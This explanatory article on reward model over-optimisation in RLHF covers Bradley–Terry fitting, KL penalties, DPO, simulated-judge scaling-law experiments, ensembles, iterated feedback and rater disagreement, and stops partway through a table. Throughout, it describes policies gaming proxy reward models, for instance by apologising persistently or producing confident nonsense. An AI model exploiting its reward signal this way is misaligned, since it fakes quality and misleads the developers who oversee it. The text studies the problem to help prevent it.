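# Reward model over-optimisation and preference data for helpfulness, humour and empathy

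## From human comparisons to a score that a model is trained to maximise

Reward model over-optimisation is a failure in the training of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers want these models to give answers that people find good, but nobody can write "good" down as a formula. So they collect human comparisons of answers, use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer, and then train the chat model to score highly. Because the score is only an estimate of what people want, raising it improves the answers up to a point, after which they get worse even as the score keeps rising.

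The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers apply it late in training a chat model, after the model has learned to predict text and has practised on example answers written by people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern with about 40 contractors and comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. Developers have since added rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that such checks do not cover tone, style or helpfulness in general. People still have to judge whether a joke is funny or a reply is kind.

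### One comparison

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chat model answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the preferred one. The person who chooses is called a rater, annotator or labeller.

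The winning answer was right and the losing one was out of date, but the winner was also longer, politer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences led the rater to choose it, or how strong the preference was. Some early projects had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers then reduced the marks to a binary choice for training, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A winning answer may also be wrong, because the rater only has to prefer it to the other one.

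Developers accept such limited information because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Ranking several answers at once also produces many comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that predicts words, has made way for a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. To get from labels to numbers, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

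$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other. If the reward model initially scores "Zuma" and "Ramaphosa" equally, the loss on that pair is 0.69. Each training step raises the score of "Ramaphosa" relative to "Zuma". By the time the gap is 2, the loss has dropped to 0.13 and further steps widen the gap much more slowly.

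Because only differences between scores enter the formula, adding ten to every score for a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. (OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.) A bigger problem is that the reward model must extrapolate to score answers unlike any that raters compared, and many different extrapolations fit the same labels equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point and also cautions that using the formula does not commit anyone to the view that human values really are single numbers. The formula is a convenient way to turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise.

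### Training the policy

The policy, written π, is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before preference training. Developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score. The second charges the policy for moving away from where it started. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree, its unit is the nat, and β sets the price of each nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from, and without a restraint the policy may collapse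 onto a few high-scoring answers. The InstructGPT team gave over-optimisation itself as the reason.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot e^{\,r/\beta}}{Z}$$

The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. When one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other answer are multiplied by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 22,000 if β is 0.1. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was before. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead approach the solution gradually. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and many small updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

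Best-of-n sampling uses the same reward model but leaves the policy unchanged, so it needs no further training. However, the system must generate n answers for every reply and return the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model instead. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above round to express the reward through the policy: r equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference, and the loss on a preference pair becomes

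$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises a loss directly on the preference pairs, with no reinforcement learning. In 2023 experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat the older pipeline of a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. Later theoretical results, reviewed by Liu and colleagues, are more mixed, and favour an explicit reward model when data are scarce or the assumptions fit badly. DPO relies on the same labels and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it does not avoid over-optimisation.

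### A three-answer example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is good, B is fair, and the reference policy gives each about half the time. C is rare and bad, perhaps a long and confident piece of nonsense, but the reward model overrates it. In this example, an answer's true quality is the gold reward, and the learned score meant to stand for it is the proxy reward.

| | A | B | C |
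|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality (gold reward) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Learned score (proxy reward) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Before training, expected true quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.737. Now set β to 1. The multipliers are e^0.9 = 2.46, e^0.6 = 1.82 and e^1.5 = 4.48, which turn the three probabilities into weights of 1.205, 0.893 and 0.090. Dividing by their sum, 2.188, gives new probabilities of 0.551, 0.408 and 0.041, and an expected true quality of 0.745. The same steps with smaller β fill in the rest:

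| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy | Expected true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.551 | 0.408 | 0.041 | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.489 | 0.109 | 0.401 | 1.108 | 0.546 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.940 | 1.463 | 0.147 | 3.48 |

Light training helps because it moves probability from B to A, and the reward model ranks those two answers correctly. The gain peaks near β = 0.9 and has nearly all gone by β = 0.5. As β falls further, C comes to hold most of the probability. The values in the proxy column never fall, so a developer who looked only at that column would pick the last row.

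The flaw would have been hard to spot beforehand. Under the reference policy, the proxy overstates true quality by only 0.028 on average. If raters compared random pairs of answers from that policy, fewer than four pairs in a hundred would compare C with A or B. The reward model gives C a 65 per cent chance of beating A, while the true qualities imply 31 per cent. It could still score well on held-out comparisons despite this error, because so few of them would involve C and a different answer.

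Best-of-n has the same problem. With four drafts, expected true quality rises to 0.82, because C appears in only 8 per cent of sets of four and A appears in most of the others. With sixteen drafts it falls to 0.68, and with a hundred, when C is almost certain to be among them, it falls to 0.21. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured the same rise and fall with trained reward models.

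### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF* reports that John Schulman, one of the researchers behind RLHF at OpenAI, defines over-optimisation as what happens when optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and then harms it. This is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and so does better on those but worse on fresh examples of the same task. Lambert explains in a later chapter of the same textbook that in over-optimisation the model does get better at earning the score, but the score was never quite the right measure.

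Testing on new prompts exposes overfitting, but it does not expose over-optimisation if the same reward model scores the answers, because the policy's high scores carry over to the new prompts. Detecting over-optimisation requires judging the answers by some other means.

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, formalises it for RLHF by writing the score as a mixture αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality and s is a feature that raters happened to reward but that has no value in use. The solution above then multiplies each answer's probability by exp((αq + (1 − α)s)/β). Lowering β strengthens the effect of s as well as q, and s can come to dominate the selection.

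### Where the error comes from

In the conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) treated the whole pipeline as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists three sources of error from that talk.

Approximation error is the part that no amount of data would remove, because the reward model cannot represent the preferences in question. A function that gives each answer one score cannot fit two raters who want opposite things. Estimation error comes from having a limited number of pairs, so that the reward model learns accidents of the sample; C's inflated score could easily be one. Optimisation error arises in training the policy, and in Lambert's gloss it means training too hard against an imperfect score. (Statisticians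 generally use the term for failing to reach the optimum. Here the damage comes from getting too close to it.)

All three assume that the labels are correct, but a fourth source is that the labels may not express what anyone wants. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that they may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. InstructGPT may have had the opposite problem, with raters rewarding too much hedging. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and discussed the ball's size, weight and density, although the pumpkin would very probably explode. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They suspected that raters had therefore tended to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model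 had learned to do the same. If they were right, the reward model had fitted its labels well, and more labels of the same sort would only have reinforced the problem.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) borrows a distinction from survey research. Some responses express a real preference, while others are non-attitudes, given only because the rater had to answer; preferences that the rater constructs on the spot from whatever seems salient; or artefacts of how the question was asked. The paper proposes checking whether a rater chooses the same way a week later or under another wording, and leaving out responses that fail every test. That seems sound, but it multiplies the cost of each label. For most comparisons, the InstructGPT team collected only one label, from one contractor, to save money.

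More pairs reduce estimation error, and a more flexible reward model reduces approximation error. A higher β or stopping training earlier limits how much the policy can exploit these errors, but none of these measures corrects wrong labels.

### One number for helpfulness, humour and empathy

Training has to move probability from worse answers to better ones, so it needs an overall judgement of which of two answers is better. Separate scores for helpfulness, humour and empathy would not settle this when one answer is funnier and the other kinder, because someone would still have to weigh those qualities against each other. In RLHF, the rater does this implicitly for each pair, and the reward model learns a blend of all those judgements. According to Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, the resulting single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along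 with the rater's psychology and culture and even the layout of the screen.

Helpfulness, humour and empathy are each hard to label for different reasons. Helpfulness depends on what the user was trying to do, which a rater often has to guess, and on whether the answer is true, which the rater cannot always check. Humour has no correct answer to label against, and readers differ in what they find funny. The person in distress can judge empathy, but the rater is usually a stranger reading the exchange afterwards, who can see whether the words sound caring but not whether they helped. Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading models of early 2025. One is in neat rhymed couplets, and the other is looser and includes a line about the fish's three-second memory. Readers can prefer one of the poems, but it is much harder to say what would make that preference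 correct.

Combining the qualities into one score can give some users a worse reply even when every label is sincere. Gans treats the score as a weighted sum of several qualities, with weights that training fixes once. Suppose a user writes that their cat has knocked a phone into the bath. A joking reply scores 0.9 for humour and 0.2 for empathy, and a gentle reply scores 0.2 for humour and 0.9 for empathy. If the weights are 0.6 on humour and 0.4 on empathy, the joking reply scores 0.62 overall and the gentle one 0.48. If both replies were equally likely before training, the trained policy at β = 0.02 is about 1,100 times as likely to give the joking reply as the gentle one. A user who typed the same words in tears, and whose own weights are 0.1 on humour and 0.9 on empathy, will almost always get the joking reply, which is worth 0.27 to them, although the gentle one would be worth 0.83.

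Gans's alternative is to keep the policy broad and choose among its answers at the time of use, with weights that suit the occasion. This requires the system to draft several answers to every request and know what the user wants, and Gans accepts that training the preference into the policy can be better where drafting is slow or expensive. Gans also proves that if the score is accurate and everyone shares the same weights, training on it can only help, but neither condition is easy to meet for jokes and sympathy.

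## Optimising against a simulated judge

Measuring over-optimisation requires a second judgement of every answer, in addition to the reward model's. Human raters soon become too expensive for this, because the effects are small and each point on a curve needs many labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing people with a simulated judge.

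"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as a gold model, treating its scores as the truth. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, and scored the resulting answers with both this proxy and the gold model. Getting the gold score, which nobody can see in ordinary training, took only one more pass through a network.

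As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest of 10 answers. The answer it ranked highest of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. From the first answer to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Zero is the average for the starting policy, and one unit of gold score is one standard deviation. Scores on a single prompt vary widely, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

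### The shape of the curves

To put different runs on one axis, the researchers measured how far each had moved from the starting policy in KL divergence. For best-of-n this depends on n alone. Rank all possible answers by proxy score from 0 to 1, so that a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The winner among n draws then has density nu^(n−1) at rank u, and averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives

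$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Four drafts come to 0.64 nats, a thousand to 5.9, and sixty thousand to only 10. For a small change in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d, which behaves more like a distance. They found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

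Here α and β are constants fitted to each set of runs, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score initially rises, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the gold score's peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Condition at the peak | α − 2βd = 0 | α − β − β log d = 0 |
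| Distance at the peak | d = α/2β | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score is back to zero at | 4 times the peak's KL | about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen for illustration, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats or about 1,400 drafts. Most of that gain comes early, since sixteen drafts give 0.99 and a hundred give 1.18. Sixty thousand drafts, six hundred times as many, give slightly less, at 1.16.

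The reinforcement learning peak is far more sensitive to the constants, because they appear in an exponent. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to 20 nats and raises its gold score to 1.79. A small improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more optimisation, but a developer who gets β slightly wrong will badly misjudge when to stop.

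Both formulas describe the data but were not derived from theory. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But the researchers did test the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the scores well when they then ran the experiment with 60,000.

Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse through over-optimisation, so a KL of 10 nats does not indicate the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

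### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did predictably better. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, and the whole benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons made little difference. Validation loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

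Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had thought a larger policy might exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes, and warned that the pattern may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were not.

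### Why the gold score falls

Noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random error, and that the gold score and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Then an answer's gold score is, on average, half as far above the mean as its proxy score. An answer 4 points above the mean on the proxy averages 2 points above on the gold score, and an answer 6 points above averages 3. The gold score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it does not fall.

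The judge's score falls only if the proxy's error grows as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers might always be better within the range of lengths in the training data. A proxy that has learned "longer is better" will keep rewarding length far beyond that range, where it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to such failures, and interpret the decrease in β with proxy size as a gain in robustness. Ordinary noise accounts for part of the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α.

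### The same pattern with human labels and in DPO

Anthropic had made a related check with human comparisons earlier in 2022, while training an assistant to be helpful and harmless. Its researchers split their comparisons in half and trained one preference model, their name for a reward model, on each half. They optimised policies against the first model and scored the answers with both. The scores agreed early in training but later diverged, with the second model scoring the answers lower. Larger preference models were more robust. This check needs no simulated judge and exposes errors caused by chance features of one half of the data, but it misses rater biases present in both halves because both models will have learned them.

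Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still rises and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. The gold standard was an LLM judge, GPT-4, prompted to compare each summary with one written by a person.

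For each method, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When the settings allowed a lot of movement, the best model often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better, especially under IPO. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well, so these data don't settle which curve is right.

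The cause seems to be that very different policies can minimise the DPO loss, because it depends only on how far training has moved the two answers in each pair relative to each other. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one rater prefers A to B while another prefers B to A. The loss is lowest when training changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B can meet this condition, but so can one that lowers both and puts nearly all its probability on C, which no rater has seen. In a toy problem with a single preference, all three methods moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences outside the data.

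Over-optimisation is also hard to detect from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between how accurately a model separated preferred from rejected answers and how often the simulated judge chose its summaries.

### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and a given prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The average gain Δ over the starting policy then satisfies

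$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The KL part of the bound reflects how slowly the best of many draws improves as the number of draws grows. For large N, the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A KL divergence of K nats allows about as much selection as taking the best of e^K answers, and substituting N = e^K gives σ√(2K). This explains why the gain in earlier experiments rose at first with the square root of KL.

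The data part uses the same fact. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers, and in this theory the labels give no information about any other answer, so the expected value of any other answer is the average. However large its KL budget, the policy can do no better than the best known answer that suits the prompt. At most about 2pM known answers suit it, and replacing N with that number gives σ√(2 log 2pM).

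A developer can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of this ceiling when both budgets are large. This is because M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among √(2M) answers and so rank them completely, and the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M. The proof also works for noisy Bradley–Terry labels if there are enough of them.

Extra data therefore raise the ceiling very little. The ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so squaring that number multiplies the ceiling by √2. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by about 41 per cent, and going from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by less than 3 per cent.

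The theory's assumption that answers are unrelated is a strong one. Real reward models can learn from some pairs that clear answers beat muddled ones and apply this to answers they have never seen, but the theory represents such generalisation only through p, the overlap between prompts. The case for the law therefore depends on the experiment. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these and recorded the highest gold score each could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 drafts per prompt.

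With noiseless labels, a line in √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in those peaks across all three proxy sizes. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it accounted for 99.2 per cent, against 80 per cent for a line in √M and 57 per cent for a line in M. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, the fit dropped to about 95 or 96 per cent. A line in log M fitted nearly as well throughout, and marginally better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results are therefore strong evidence for very slow growth but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

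The design makes the result less general than the formula suggests. The researchers always added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs each, so the experiment does not separate the value of more labels from the value of more varied prompts. They also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer does not have. Under the theory, the KL budget should grow with log(pM), which is at most about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons. But the researchers did not train any policy by reinforcement learning, and the figure does not apply to that method because it uses up KL much faster than best-of-n.

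### Several reward models in place of one

If more labels help so slowly, a developer might try to get more out of the labels already collected. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the simulation with open models, but trained five proxies instead of one. All five learned from the same labels and differed only in the random starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Such models can extrapolate differently, so if only some of them overrate an answer, their scores will disagree.

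The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores. The invented scores below show how five models might score A and C from the three-answer example, where A is good and C is overrated nonsense.

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5, 2.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The mean still favours C, because two badly wrong models outweigh three that are nearly right. The two cautious rules favour A.

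The experiments supported this reasoning. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 drafts, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by up to about 30 per cent when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 per cent when Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of them. Neither cautious rule over-optimised in either case, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. An ensemble of four models gave most of the benefit.

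Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate it, and that larger penalty reduced performance considerably.

Ensembles catch errors on which their members disagree. These five models were all trained on the same set of labels, and the mistakes added to those labels were random. If the labels had consistently favoured confident nonsense, all five models would have overrated it and the variance between their scores would have stayed low.

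### Repeated rounds of fresh feedback

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, retrain the proxy and optimise again. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that if a policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same throughout, the gold score gains an extra βd log k. Maximising the new formula over d shows that the peak would be k times as high and at k times the distance, so four rounds would quadruple the best achievable gain. Gao and colleagues said their result could hold only up to some number of rounds.

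*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round added gold labels for answers to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and went below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if each round had restarted from the original policy. For most variants, the gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant tested.

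Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Some of that advantage surely comes from quantity, since a thousand comparisons is very few. But proxies trained on only the latest thousand also clearly beat the first round, so fresh comparisons help even when the amount of training data stays the same.

Restarting each round from the original policy was also important, because it removed the faults introduced by earlier optimisation, though it discarded the rest of that optimisation too. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, and by then its answers were too uniform to give further training much to select from.

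The simulation leaves out the cost of paying human raters for new labels in each round, and the possibility that the raters change between rounds.

### A reward model that follows the policy

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. They illustrate the problem with a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began apologising persistently, its scores rose, and training collapsed.

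Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's latest hidden states as well as the text. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that a language model computes while processing an answer, and they change as training changes the policy. The researchers compared the hidden states behind answers that exploited a reward model with those behind normal answers. Average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting answers and 0.75 among the normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. R2M uses a small trainable module to pass the hidden states to the reward model. After every policy update, it retrains only that module and the scoring layer, which keeps the extra computation small.

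On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a length-corrected win rate of 22.9 per cent before reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 28.4 per cent, and adding R2M raised it to 34.5 per cent. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate was only 25.4 per cent, so the states seem to help. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

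These are good results, but they do not establish that R2M would have stopped the apologies. R2M makes new training pairs from the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and labels the highest-scoring one as the winner. If the reward model already overrates apologies, an apologetic answer may well win, and retraining would strengthen the mistake. Higher win rates at the end of training also do not show whether the gold score would have fallen with more training. Testing that would require tracking both scores well past the peak, as in the simulated-judge experiments.

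### When a KL penalty fails

The usual protection against over-optimisation is a KL penalty in the training objective, but Gao and colleagues found it surprisingly weak. Raising the penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL without changing the gold score at any given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The penalty also allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL with no matching gain in gold score, so they ran their other experiments without it. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

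A more basic problem is that KL is a poor guide to how much harm a policy change can do. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's usefulness depends on how quickly the reward model's errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose one answer in a million has a score that is too high by 1,000 or more. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of its probability raises its average score by about 10 or more. The KL is roughly 0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001), less a small correction for the other answers, or about 0.08 nats. If one answer in a hundred million is overrated by 10,000 or more, giving such answers 0.1 per cent of the probability produces the same rise for 0.01 nats. The larger the error, the less KL the same rise requires. In both cases at least 99 per cent of the policy's answers are unchanged, so the higher average score reflects no real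 improvement. Since the required KL can be made as small as one likes, no fixed penalty per nat prevents this.

If a reward model's errors follow a bell curve, large errors are so rare that a policy cannot exploit them while staying close to the original model. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, shifting their average by 10 requires a KL divergence of 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed like this, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they note that heavy-tailed distributions are common in other fields and that future sources of reward may have them.

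Light-tailed errors alone do not prevent the usual rise and fall in quality, because avoiding the fall also requires errors to be unrelated to quality. In the three-answer example, no error was larger than 1.4, but strong optimisation still ruined the policy because the most overrated answer was also the worst.

### One judge, always consistent

In all the simulations, the gold score is correct by definition, whereas real training has no such score. For the riddle about holes and water, the winning answer out of 30,000 drafts described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge". The experiment therefore counts the pothole answer as better, though most people would say that optimisation had found a flaw in the gold model. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is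 that their design cannot measure any gap between the labels and what people want.

The gold model also always chooses the same answer when given the same pair, whereas human raters in the studies that Coste and colleagues cite agreed on only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs. Later experiments tried to allow for this by adding random noise to the labels, but random noise is the least harmful kind of disagreement. If a quarter of labels are independent mistakes, the correct answer still wins three in four comparisons on every pair, and collecting more labels makes the ranking clearer. If instead a quarter of raters sincerely and consistently want the opposite of what the rest want, a reward model trained without rater identities is fitted to the same three-to-one split. More labels again make the majority's ranking clearer, and the harder a developer optimises for it, the worse the answers become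 for the minority.

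## When raters disagree about which answer is better

Human raters often disagree, but most public preference datasets don't show how often, because either a single rater labelled each pair or the publishers merged several raters' labels into one. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels from the creators of two datasets.

In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Researchers who compared the two datasets treated a one-point gap between a rater's scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one had a significant preference. They found that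 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. One pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100 per cent.

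| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | One refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and invented facts | 14% | 24% |

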